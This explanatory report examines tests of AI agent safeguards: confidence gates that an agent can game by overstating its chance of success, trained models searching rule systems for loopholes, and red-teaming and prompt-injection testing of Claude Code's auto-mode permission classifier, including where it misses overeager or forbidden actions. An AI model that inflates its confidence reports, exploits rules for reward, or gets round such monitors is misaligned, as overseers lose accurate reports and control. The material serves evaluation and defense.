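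Chen's experts care only about their scores. An agent that gains from acting is closer to a case Boutilier studied in 2012, where the expert has its own preferences about the decision. His solution was to compensate the expert for decisions it dislikes. For an AI agent, this could mean giving the same reward for correctly asking permission as for acting alone. This seems to be the simplest fix when the developer controls the reward, but it doesn't address the incentives of an owner who profits when the agent acts.

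### When the user decides

In *The Confidence Game* (October 2026), Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti replace the automatic gate with a user who decides whether to delegate a task. The agent collects a fee whenever the user delegates, even if it then fails. The only penalty for a false report is losing the user's trust in the next round. The user must delegate to find out whether the agent would succeed.

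Honest reporting is provably not an equilibrium in this two-round game, meaning an agent could gain by departing from it. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would blame a failure after a confident report on bad luck, so bluffing would not harm the agent's reputation.

The researchers then gave the agent's role to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and told it its true chance of success, either 85% or 15%. It claimed 85% on 56% of the hard tasks. The instructions called the model "strategic" and said that such an agent's signal need not match the truth, so the result shows how the model plays a role that permits deception, not how often it would deceive unprompted. Other wordings produced rates of up to 86%.

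At the measured rate, a user who believed the reports would lose 68% of what an honest agent could have added. Knowing how the agent reports would recover only 29% of that loss, because the reports no longer contain the rest of the information. A higher threshold worked in the trilemma because the accuracy penalty punished large lies more than small ones. The Confidence Game has no such penalty, and the user can't tell weak cases from strong ones once both produce the same report.

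### Commitment and separate reporters

Lovén and colleagues propose two remedies, the first of which is commitment. The operator decides in advance which actions the agent may take alone and sends everything else to a competent person or system, and the agent is bound to report honestly. This preserves helpfulness and calibration but reduces the agent's autonomy. However, they assume in their proof that something enforces honest reporting, which is the original problem. The fixed list of permitted actions is still useful because the agent can't get past it by claiming high confidence. How useful it is depends on how carefully people review the other actions.

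The other remedy is to have a second model, the critic, estimate the acting agent's chance of success, and to reward it during training only for accuracy. This removes the incentive to exaggerate, provided the critic isn't later rewarded for keeping the review queue short. The critic needs as much information about the task as the acting agent has. Classifier-based gates also take the decision away from the acting agent, but they assess whether an action is acceptable rather than whether it will succeed.

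A critic can have a good average score and still make errors that change the gate's decisions. If its estimates are off by 10 percentage points, its expected Brier score worsens by only 0.01. But an error of that size can make the critic report a 75% chance as 85%, which gets the task past an 80% threshold. Testers should count wrong decisions near the threshold as well as checking the critic's average accuracy. The experiment on Qwen tested neither remedy.

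It is also unclear how many deployed agents face the trilemma. Lovén and colleagues say that standard methods of training language models on human preferences include no penalty for miscalibration. Models trained this way may be overconfident simply because people prefer confident answers. The researchers expect calibration rewards to become common, but their examples are types of system, such as coding assistants and medical AIs, rather than particular agents trained with both rewards. A launch team can find out more by asking its developers what reward the agent received for a blocked task.

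### Comparing reports with and without the gate

Arghal and colleagues also ran an experiment that a launch team could adapt. They asked gpt-oss-120b the same mathematics questions both with and without the game, this time without telling it its chance of success. The results cover 1,088 pairs of answers to 478 questions.

| | Asked plainly | Asked inside the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
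| Share of answers correct | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Share correct when confidence was 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

Overconfidence doubled, but only a little over a third of the increase came from higher stated confidence. The rest came from less accurate answers, and the researchers could not identify why accuracy fell. A team that recorded only overconfidence would have attributed the whole increase to exaggeration.

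For a confidence gate, the test could run as follows:

1. Choose several hundred tasks with checkable results, including many on which the agent succeeds less often than the threshold requires. Run each one repeatedly to estimate the true chance. Twenty runs leave a margin of about 0.2 either way on a task with a 70% chance, so the team should draw conclusions from groups of tasks.
2. Give the agent each task in separate sessions with the product's real instructions, once without mentioning the gate and once with its threshold and benefits explained. Add a version with neutral text of the same length, in case longer instructions alone change the answers.
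3. Repeat the test with different thresholds. If the reports cluster just above 0.7 when the threshold is 0.7 and just above 0.9 when it is 0.9, the agent is aiming at the gate.
4. Carry out every task in an isolated copy of the system, including those that the gate would block, and grade all versions alike. In the mathematics experiment, 16.6% of the answers inside the game were not a bare option letter, against 0.5% of the plain ones, and a grader that read only the first letter would have marked them wrong.
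5. Record confidence and accuracy separately, along with the share of failing tasks that the gate lets through.

Comparing an agent's confidence reports on the same task takes fewer trials than comparing its reports with outcomes. If the change in confidence has a standard deviation of 0.2 across tasks, about 175 tasks are enough to detect an average increase of 0.05 with 5% error rates. Comparing reports with outcomes would take roughly 750 outcomes.

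Comparing an agent's confidence reports with and without mention of a gate can miss exaggeration that the agent learned in training. An agent trained with a gate may overstate its confidence even when nobody mentions one, and the two sets of reports will then match. To catch this, the team can run the same tasks on a version saved before that training, and check the reports the trained agent gave when no gate was mentioned against its actual success rates.

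The right fix depends on how the agent's stated confidence is distorted. If it is too high but still rises with the chance of success, a higher threshold may be enough, and the team should repeat the test at the new threshold. If the agent states nearly the same confidence for right and wrong answers, no threshold will separate them, and the gate needs evidence from a source other than the agent.

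## Using simulation and trained models to search for loopholes

The tests described so far start from known attacks, such as fake accounts, a patient climb or an exaggerated confidence report. A program can also search for attacks that nobody has listed by playing the agent's owner in a simulated version of the scheme, trying many strategies and keeping those that benefit the owner.

### The search loop

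The method has five steps:

1. The designers write down the rules in a form the program can use.
2. A simulator works out the effects of any course of action under those rules.
3. An artificial participant proposes strategies and receives a reward for its outcome, such as the money it ends up with.
4. The designers collect the strategies that obey the rules but defeat their purpose.
5. They patch the rules against those strategies and start again.

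If defeating a rule's purpose brings a higher reward than serving it, the search will tend to move toward strategies that defeat it, even if nobody tells the participant to cheat. But a high reward doesn't prove that a strategy is a loophole, because an excellent honest agent also gets a high reward. Step 4 therefore needs a definition of the rule's purpose that doesn't depend on the reward.

### Paid bidders and evolving tax schemes

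An early version of this loop used human participants. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) used a new design for its first auction of radio licences in July 1994. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) reviews how economists used laboratory experiments to test broad rules while the FCC was still writing them, and later to develop the software and manage the first auctions. The FCC's *Auction Test Data* records that in a test in August 2000, graduate students acting as bidders earned money both for winning licences below an assigned value and for discovering defects in the program. Without the payment for defects, a student who found a profitable one would have had a reason to keep quiet about it.

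One flaw in the auction design could be found without laboratory experiments. *The Greatest Auction in History*, by McAfee, McMillan and Wilkie, explains that when all licences are on sale at once over many rounds, each bidder would prefer to wait and see what the others will pay, but if everyone waits, nobody bids. The economists Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson closed this loophole with an activity rule, which makes bidders stay active on a fixed share of the licences they hope to win.

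The patch also had a weakness, because under a 50% rule a bidder who wants 12 licences has to bid on only six. Prices can then stop rising while bidders still want about twice as many licences as are on offer. The first auctions therefore raised the requirement in stages, from 33% to 67% and then to 100%.

Hemberg, Rosen and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting tax evasion*, replaced the people with two evolving populations. One consisted of tax schemes, each a sequence of transactions. The other consisted of audit score sheets, which divide a fixed total of suspicion points among types of transaction. If a scheme creates a deductible loss d and its audit score is s, which stands for the chance of an audit, then

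fitness of the scheme = d(1 − s),

and the fitness of the score sheet is the same number with a minus sign. In each generation, the program kept the fitter schemes and sheets, then combined and altered them to make new ones.

The researchers checked whether the program could find a known scheme that uses a chain of partnerships to erase the taxable gain on a hotel. When no score sheet could detect this scheme, it appeared in 34% of runs and then took over. When the sheets could detect every profitable pattern, no scheme did well. In a third experiment, each sheet had to give one pattern zero points, to represent limited audit staff. This led to cycles in which a new scheme spread quickly, the sheets slowly caught up, and another scheme exploited whatever pattern they had stopped scoring. The researchers set up this experiment to produce such cycles, so it isn't evidence that real tax systems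 behave this way, but it does show a risk for any operator whose reviewers always skip the same kind of task.

The program could combine only a short list of assets, entities and transactions, under a much simplified tax law. *Can AI expose tax loopholes?* (2025) describes a later prototype that also works from formalised rules, with the hope that adding more of them will expose unknown schemes. A language model can avoid much of this formalisation because it can read a rule and write a strategy in ordinary words.

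### How SocioHack works

In June 2026, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether rewarding a language model for results would teach it to exploit regulations. They built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems in three groups:

- **Historical (32):** real regulations, such as those on insider trading and drug patents, with later amendments removed. Each amendment had closed a known loophole, so together they serve as an answer key.
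- **Synthetic (20):** invented regulations that a language model wrote around a known type of weakness, such as a threshold or a countable target. People then checked and refined them.
- **Fictional (20):** the synthetic regulations moved to imaginary settings, such as a magical academy, with the same numbers and logic.

The searching model was Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model. It read the regulation, the scoring table and any patches so far, and wrote a plan in plain language. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the outcome by translating the plan into actions from a fixed list, applying the environment's rules of cause and effect, and calculating a score. The searching model had no access to the list of actions, the environment's rules or the removed amendments, so it couldn't try combinations of permitted actions until one scored well.

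The model wrote six plans per round. A plan that was unreadable or broke a patch earned nothing. Any other plan earned

reward = η + q,

where q is the plan's relative rank among the valid plans of that round, on a scale from 0 to 1. The first term, η, was 1 if the plan beat the best score so far and 0.5 if it did not. Training then subtracted the average reward of the six plans, so it reinforced only those that did better than the rest. The system turned each successful exploit into a patch and added it to the model's instructions for the next round. After ten rounds, the model had written 60 plans for each environment.

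### What the trained model found

Liu and colleagues compared training with three methods that leave the model unchanged and have the same budget. Repeated sampling requests all the plans at once, without feedback. Iterative prompting shows the model each new patch, and evolutionary search combines and alters the best plans. Recall is the share of loopholes in the answer key that a method found, and precision is the share of its strategies that matched a loophole in the key.

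| Method | Historical recall | Historical precision | Synthetic recall | Fictional recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 53.75% | 84.34% | 44.15% | 60.60% |
| Iterative prompting | 42.81% | 79.32% | 46.46% | 50.92% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.44% | 78.73% | 52.39% | 59.49% |
| Trained model | 61.25% | 90.85% | 51.95% | 52.10% |

On the historical rules, the trained model recovered 61.25% of the patches at 90.85% precision. But repeated sampling recovered 53.75% without any training, so a model could find most of the loopholes just by producing enough plans. On the fictional rules, repeated sampling beat the trained model by 8.5 percentage points.

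On the synthetic and fictional groups, a model trained only on the historical group beat models trained directly on those groups by more than 15 points. This would also put it ahead of repeated sampling, although the figure is for the best of several saved versions. Four other open models recovered between 46% and 52% of the historical patches after the same training. Liu and colleagues don't report how those models did before training, so it is unclear how much the training helped.

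The matching may also be too loose. In the airline-ticket environment, a single plan matched nine of the ten removed amendments. One of the nine was about auditing fuel surcharges, and the plan's only relevant advice was to include surcharges when comparing total costs, which any careful traveller would do.

About 12.8% of the trained model's distinct strategies on the historical rules matched nothing in the answer key. The study counts these as novel finds, but each could be a new loophole or a mistake. They also lower the precision figure.

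The drug-patent environment offers better evidence that the search can find loopholes that aren't in the answer key. The run's first patch closed a loophole that Congress had closed in 2003. The next ones limited payments that delay generic drugs; the Supreme Court opened such payments to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches limited repeated lawsuits and small product changes that extend a monopoly. Bills before Congress would do much the same, but as of 2026 none had become law. An answer key made only of enacted amendments would have left these practices out. However, lawyers and legislators had already debated them in public, so the model's training data may have included them.

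### Human checks on the judge and the simulator

A language model decided whether each strategy matched an amendment, and two people checked 100 of its decisions. They agreed with each other on 83, and a third person settled the rest. The model agreed with the final human verdict on 93 of the 100. In three of its seven errors, it wrongly counted a strategy as a match when the strategy merely did what the amendment required, and in the other four it missed a real match.

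The simulator did less well. Eight people checked how it had translated 64 plans into actions, which determined the reward, with two people checking each plan. They accepted the translation in 89.8% of checks, but this includes 18 plans for which the simulator had recorded no action, and nobody objected to those. Among the other 46 plans, both checkers accepted the translation for only 34, or 74%.

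Liu and colleagues also tested whether the model had learned to produce plans that the simulator scores well instead of plans that exploit the rules. They showed the searching model 441 pairs of plans, each with one plan that had scored points and one that had not, and asked which would score higher. It chose correctly 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance, and its answers depended heavily on which plan came first. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule the problem out, because training can push a model towards whatever scores well without making it able to predict the scores.

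None of these checks covered the simulator's assumptions about cause and effect. If an environment underestimated how often airlines catch passengers who skip a flight, the plan would still look profitable, and the checkers would still approve the translation.

### Why patching didn't settle down

In five historical environments, the researchers ran the loop for 100 rounds instead of ten. Most of the highest scores came early, but the model kept finding loopholes until the end. The drug-patent environment finished with 64 loopholes and 58 patches.

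The patches had some effect. In the last round, no plan passed in four of the environments, and 17% passed in the fifth. But the patches tended to address the visible form of an exploit and not its mechanism, so many of the later plans used the same trick and described it in the language of the patch.

Heavier penalties didn't solve this either. With penalties multiplied by 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still recovered most of the historical ones. When asked to examine its own strategies, the model caught only 37% of them.

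### How far the results apply to a new tier scheme

The historical rules, their loopholes and their amendments are all public, and Qwen's training data probably covered many of them. A new tier scheme has no such history, so the fictional rules are a better guide to how well the search would work on one. Repeated sampling found 60.6% of the loopholes in the fictional rules, more than in the historical rules, which suggests that the search doesn't depend on remembering a particular law.

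The search may still depend on the model remembering a type of loophole. The synthetic and fictional environments came from a list of ten known weaknesses, and a tier scheme also has familiar parts, such as star ratings and probation periods. If a search quickly suggests fake reviews, that shows the model knows about fake reviews, but it is weak evidence that the model would find a flaw in an unusual rule, such as the correction-rate formula that shuts out perfect agents.

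Simulator errors should be a smaller problem for a tier scheme than for a law. SocioHack needed a language model to predict how an institution would respond, whereas a promotion rule is usually already software. The launch team can run the real code on a test copy and simulate only the customers, reviewers and outside sellers, varying its assumptions about them. If a strategy works only when reviewers miss nine abuses in ten, the report on the strategy should state that condition.

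A plausible strategy may also fail in practice. A language model rated the feasibility of the trained model's strategies from 1 to 4, averaging 2.80 for the historical rules, 2.22 for the synthetic ones and 1.86 for the fictional ones. Nobody tried the strategies out, and Liu and colleagues describe the output as "adversarial hypothesis generation rather than legal advice". Unlike a legislature, a launch team can carry out each strategy on the test copy and see whether the agent gets promoted.

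### Language models and random shocks

A conventional stress test, which doesn't need a language model, draws thousands of random shocks, such as a run of failed tasks or a sudden fall in ratings, and measures how well the system performs under them.

*Stablecoin Design with Adversarial-Robust Multi-Agent Systems via Trust-Weighted Signal Aggregation* (You, Kuehlkamp and Joshi, January 2026) uses a simulated market of 12 agents, two of them attackers, to test a program that manages a stablecoin's reserves. A stablecoin is a digital currency that aims to hold a fixed price, usually with the help of reserves. The researchers argue for simulated participants because language-model agents, unlike random shocks, can respond to the content of the news, invent attacks that nobody specified, and leave a record of their reasons.

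The argument is reasonable, but the study doesn't test it. A simulation takes 45 to 90 seconds with language-model agents and milliseconds with random shocks, so the researchers used scripted stand-ins for the 1,200 large runs, which needed about a thousandth as much computation. They tried real language models only as a proof of concept, which confirmed that the models returned usable output and produced three crisis scenarios. They left a direct comparison with conventional testing, and a check against data from real crises, to future work. At the speed of the language-model agents, 1,200 simulations would take 15 to 30 hours, so at least a small comparison seems feasible.

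In a replica of a 2020 market crash, the new program kept the largest departure from the target price to 3.2%, compared with 7.4% for an older design. It does this partly by giving less weight to agents that act in step with others or sell as the price falls, and scripted attackers tend to do both. This result and the reported 72% detection rate are therefore weak evidence of how the program would perform against attackers who use other methods. You et al. acknowledge that attackers who imitate ordinary traders may escape detection.

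For a tier scheme, simulations with random shocks can show how often a mediocre agent reaches Tier 3 by luck, or how often a bad week demotes a good one, but they are very unlikely to find a deliberate strategy. If a tenth of an honest agent's orders are tiny, the chance that random draws produce 200 tiny orders in a row is one in 10²⁰⁰. A trained model that reads the rule might suggest placing those orders in its first plan. The team can then turn the plan into a script and run it thousands of times with random variation to learn how reliably it works and what it costs.

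### Setting up the loop for the three-tier example

The searching model plays an owner who wants to profit from the $5,000 limit. Its reward should be the unreviewed spending the owner keeps, minus the cost of getting there. If the model were rewarded just for reaching Tier 3, it would mostly find good agents.

The model should know what a real owner would know and very little else.

| Information | Show it? | Reason |
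|---|---|---|
| Promotion rule, fees and spending limit | Yes | Any owner can read them |
| Patches from earlier rounds | Yes | Owners would see the new terms |
| The simulator's actions and assumptions about customers | No | The model might exploit errors in the simulator |
| The test for an undeserved promotion | No | The model might write plans that merely sound deserving |
| The team's own list of attacks | No | The team needs it to measure what the search misses |
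| The audit schedule | No | Owners would have to work it out |

Insiders know more than owners do, so the team can run a separate search in which the model also sees the audit schedule.

The hidden list of attacks serves the same purpose as the removed amendments in SocioHack. The attack tree has five routes to Tier 3. If the search finds only three, it has missed two known attacks, and the team should expect it to miss unknown ones too.

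The instructions should ask for the highest profit within the rules and not mention loopholes. Liu and colleagues found that models often refused when asked to hack a system, but almost never when asked to maximise a score. Since repeated sampling worked so well in their study, the team can start with that and train a model only if sampling stops finding loopholes.

After each round, a separate judge picks out the profitable plans that lead to an undeserved promotion. The searching model shouldn't do this itself, because it recognised few of its own loopholes. A person then tries each selected plan on the test copy, and the team patches only those that work.

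With a minimum order size in place, the cheapest route to Tier 3 in the attack tree was 200 staged orders from 20 fake customers. If the search proposes that route and the team responds by limiting each customer to ten orders, nothing changes, because 20 customers can still place 200 orders. A limit of five forces the owner to create another 20 accounts, which adds only $300 to the cost. The $500 cap on total unreviewed spending works better than restricting this particular form of the exploit, because it removes the owner's reason to stage the orders.

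The team can track the profit of the best confirmed strategy and stop searching once it has stayed below zero for several rounds. It shouldn't wait for a round with no new strategies, which may never come. After every patch, it should rerun the earlier strategies and a group of honest newcomers, because dozens of patches could make Tier 3 unreachable for anyone.

The team also needs to protect the working exploits that the search finds and any model trained to find them. Liu and colleagues withheld the plans that someone could use against rules still in force. In their study, a model trained to exploit one set of rules got better at exploiting others, so the team should keep any such model away from ordinary work.

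## Testing an automatic approval mode with red teams and human reviewers

When an automated check replaces a person's decisions, the launch team needs to know how good those decisions were. Anthropic collected evidence on this before August 2026, when it made automatic approval the default in its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent works on a developer's computer, where it can change files, run commands and use the network. It used to ask the user before most such steps, but in auto mode a second AI model decides instead.

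### How the classifier replaces the user

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced a preview of auto mode in March 2026, meant for developers who would otherwise switch off all permission checks. Anthropic still advised them to use it in isolated environments.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 25, 2026, describes how the mode works. Some kinds of action that Anthropic considers low-risk run without a check. The rest go to a classifier, a language model used only to allow or block actions. It first makes a quick decision, under instructions to block when in doubt. If it decides to block, it reviews the action again, reasoning step by step, before making the final decision. The agent receives the reason for a block and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the agent must stop and wait for the user.

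The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. It can't read the agent's explanations, so a persuasive agent can't use them to sway its decisions. It also can't read the results of earlier commands, which keeps out instructions that an attacker has planted in a file or web page. As a result, however, the classifier often can't determine what a command refers to. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier may be unable to determine whose job it is.

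The threat model lists four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous:

- **Overeagerness:** the agent understands the task but goes further than the user would allow, for example by using a password it happened to find.
- **Honest mistakes:** it misjudges the consequences, perhaps because it takes a shared resource for a test copy.
- **Prompt injection:** planted instructions redirect it towards an attacker's goal.
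- **Misalignment:** it pursues a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it did not currently see in practice.

The classifier can block an action without identifying its cause, but testers have to separate the causes. Ordinary work produces overeager actions and mistakes, so testers can sample real sessions to measure how often the classifier misses them. A sample of past sessions won't show what an attacker who plants instructions might find, because that attacker will look for whatever the classifier misses.

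### The first measurements

Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own employees. The classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions (the false-positive rate). It let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions, or about nine, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (the false-negative rates).

With only 52 cases, the 17% is very uncertain. A standard 95% interval for a proportion p measured on n cases is

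(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

For nine misses in 52, this gives a miss rate of roughly 9% to 30%. The same formula puts the false-positive rate between 0.3% and 0.5%, so Anthropic knew auto mode's false-positive rate far more precisely than its miss rate.

The interval accounts only for random sampling error. The 52 actions came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes any overeager action that nobody noticed. If the actions that people overlook are also harder for the classifier to catch, the true rate is higher than 17%.

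The second look at each suspicious action accounts for much of the 17% miss rate. The quick verdict alone would have missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. If one action in 1,000 is overeager, the second look prevents about 810 wrong blocks in 10,000 actions and lets through one more overeager action. This is worthwhile if the missed action does less harm than the roughly 800 retries, which may be the case for a deleted draft but is unlikely for a deleted customer database.

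In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed code change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the history of that change. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

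### What human reviewers caught

In March, Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission requests. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* attributes this to approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them. By August, the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many users had stopped reviewing requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

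Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they are willing to say no to it, but a larger share of plans than of single commands may deserve rejection. As with Weber and Taneja's correction rate, planted cases are needed to show whether reviewers are still checking.

Anthropic tested how well people review permission requests with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and the dangerous command never ran. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

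The published counts are enough to work out how often the two agreed:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. Because the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, adding an ordinary reviewer after the classifier would have increased the number caught from 937 to only 943.

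Fatigue explains only part of the testers' poor result. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, so even testers who stayed as alert as they were at the start would have missed about five in six.

The trial has weaknesses, though none seems large enough to explain a difference of 75 percentage points. The testers may have been careless because their own code wasn't at risk, or more careful because they knew about the evaluation. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used. If it used a few dozen, the classifier's 89% is based on only those commands, however many people saw them. The announcement also gives no false-positive rate for either side, which matters because a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by refusing everything.

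### Typical and careful reviewers

The classifier would miss about 11 of 100 dangerous commands like those in the trial. The average tester would miss 86, and a user who had switched off the checks would let all 100 through. But an attentive reviewer who caught 95% would miss only five. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August it still recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

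A default applies to everyone who doesn't change it, so the typical user is a reasonable baseline for choosing one. If a share s of users catch 95% and the rest do as badly as the testers, the classifier lets through fewer dangerous commands whenever

5s + 86(1 − s) > 11,

which holds until s reaches about 93%. Few products have users that diligent. The calculation assumes that everyone meets equally dangerous commands, however, and the most careful reviewers may well be the ones whose agents have access to the most valuable systems.

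No published test of auto mode measured careful reviewers, so the 95% figure is invented. Anthropic also did not compare the classifier with a better version of manual approval, such as one that requests approval only for the few actions the quick verdict would block.

The operator of a tier scheme should be cautious about applying the 13.6% figure to its own staff, because a reviewer who is paid to check 20 purchases a day has a different job from a programmer who wants to dismiss a prompt. The operator can use planted requests to measure how well its staff perform. If they catch about 14%, measuring this to within five percentage points takes roughly 180 planted requests. If only one request in every 200 is planted, so that staff don't come to expect them, the test takes 36,000 requests in total. A small operator will have to accept a less precise estimate or run a separate trial.

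### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how much harm each session had done and how explicitly the user had asked for it. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, serious harm occurred without an explicit request, on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database.

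This evidence comes from real work, but the comparison is weak. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have had different habits and projects. The percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. For example, both modes could have had the same number of sessions, with 63 in each ending in serious harm. If the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 in auto mode, perhaps because a blocked attempt can itself attract a flag, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode had prevented nothing. The number of harmful sessions per 1,000 sessions in each mode would show whether serious harm was less common in auto mode, but Anthropic didn't publish it.

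### Repairing the classifier and retesting it

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks attacking the classifier. Its staff inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the classifier blocked them. They then gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, with recommendations. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

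Apollo retested the classifier on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, because a classifier trained on known attacks can score 100% on them without getting any better at catching new ones. The classifier now caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across the shared and held-out attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

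Most of the improvement seems to have carried over to the held-out attacks, which Anthropic couldn't have tuned against, although the combined figure alone doesn't rule out a repair that worked only on the shared attacks. If the classifier originally missed 12 of every 100 held-out attacks, catching half of those would leave six misses, and newly missing 2% of the other 88 would add almost two, for a total of just under eight.

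Anthropic reports neither the number of attacks nor the false-positive rate after the repair. The false-positive rate matters because a classifier can miss fewer attacks just by blocking more actions. The same team wrote both sets of attacks, and its members probably favour certain techniques, so the retest doesn't show how the classifier handles attacks from other people. Once the developers change the classifier in response to the held-out attacks that succeeded, the next retest will need new ones.

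Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes questions the pilot raised for anyone building such a monitor. One is when to step in, since a monitor that blocks risky changes as soon as the agent writes them will stop many that would never have run. Another is how much to show the monitor, because extra context helps it judge an action but can also expose it to planted instructions. Anthropic's fix gave the monitor more context, so a launch team that copied it would also need to rerun its injection tests.

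### Why 720 attacks are closer to 72

To test resistance to prompt injection, Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to write 72 scenarios that Anthropic never saw. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm such as fraud or the theft of confidential data. The testers ran each scenario ten times against each of three Claude models in auto mode. All 720 attempts on each model failed.

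By the rule of three, 720 independent failures would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, because the text of the attack stays the same and an attack that fails once will probably fail again. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude a malicious request, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 repeats. That 96% success rate describes how reliably one attack works, not how many attacks would work.

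Let ρ be the correlation between two runs of the same scenario. The 720 runs are then worth about

720 / (1 + 9ρ)

independent ones. With no correlation, that is all 720. With ρ at 0.5, it is 131, and the upper limit on the success rate rises to 2.3%. If every repeat gives the same answer, only the 72 scenarios count and the limit is about 4%. The repeats are still useful for finding attacks that work occasionally, but ten failures of one scenario are compatible with a success rate of up to 26% for that scenario. An attacker who can try 100 times needs much less than that.

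The test also provides little evidence of how much auto mode helped, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks on their own, leaving the classifier almost nothing to block. With all permission checks off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models 0.09% of the time on average. If that average covers the same three models, that is two successes in 2,160 attempts, compared with none in auto mode.

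The scenarios could measure the effect of an approval system when the agent was more vulnerable. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a rival coding agent, succeeded in 19.03% of attempts with full access and 5.83% with automatic review. Trajectory Labs had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model that was not among those tested, whereas a real attacker would tune them against the current version.

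### Requests that leave the limits unclear

Four months before the default changed, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported a much less favourable result. The researchers wrote 128 requests to cancel computing jobs, restart services, and delete stored files or code branches. The goal of each request was clear, but its limits could be vague. For instance, a user might ask the agent to cancel the old jobs in a range of ticket numbers when only some of those jobs belonged to that user. An answer key defined which items the agent was allowed to touch.

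The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something. Of the 142 that went beyond what the answer key permitted, auto mode let 115 through, a false-negative rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 19.8% of the permitted actions. Over a third of the 253 actions were outside the classifier's scope, so improving the classifier alone could not have stopped them. Among the actions it examined, the classifier missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones.

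Several actions often came from the same request, so Ji and colleagues calculated their interval, 73.8% to 87.4%, by resampling whole requests. The same precaution would suit the 72 injection scenarios.

As Ji and colleagues say, the 81% miss rate is consistent with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic's 52 cases were accidents in everyday work, while this benchmark deliberately places permitted and forbidden targets side by side. An operator needs to know how often its own users make requests like the benchmark's. Taking both rates at face value, if a tenth of an operator's dangerous actions came from such requests, the classifier would miss about 23% of dangerous actions overall.

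In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same 128 requests through newer versions of Claude Code and two rivals, and found another reason to be cautious about the 81%. Of the 143 forbidden actions that reached a checker, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in the results of earlier commands. For example, the answer key might allow the agent to delete only the user's own files when the user had never stated that limit.

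It is debatable whether these count as failures. No checker can enforce a rule it has never seen. But Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees. In one of its examples of an action to block, the user says "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name. By that standard, the classifier should have blocked many of these actions even without the missing rule.

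Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, and resubmitted the same actions.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions tested | 24 | 84 | 35 |
| Missed, original request | 67% | 92% | 80% |
| Missed, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 42% | 10% | 29% |
| Permitted actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

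Both kinds of error fell in all three products, which a stricter or more lenient checker could not have achieved. The agents also proposed no forbidden actions when they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated. However, the sentences stating the limits came from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, and real users will write worse ones.

The percentages for Claude Code are based on 24 actions, and its checker isn't consistent. In three rounds with the original requests, it missed 13, 10 and 16 of them, so a team that ran the test once could have reported a miss rate as low as 42% or as high as 67%.

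A stronger model didn't solve the problem either. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, misses fell from ten to one, but according to the log, the model had refused all 197 requests for a reasoned second verdict, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134.

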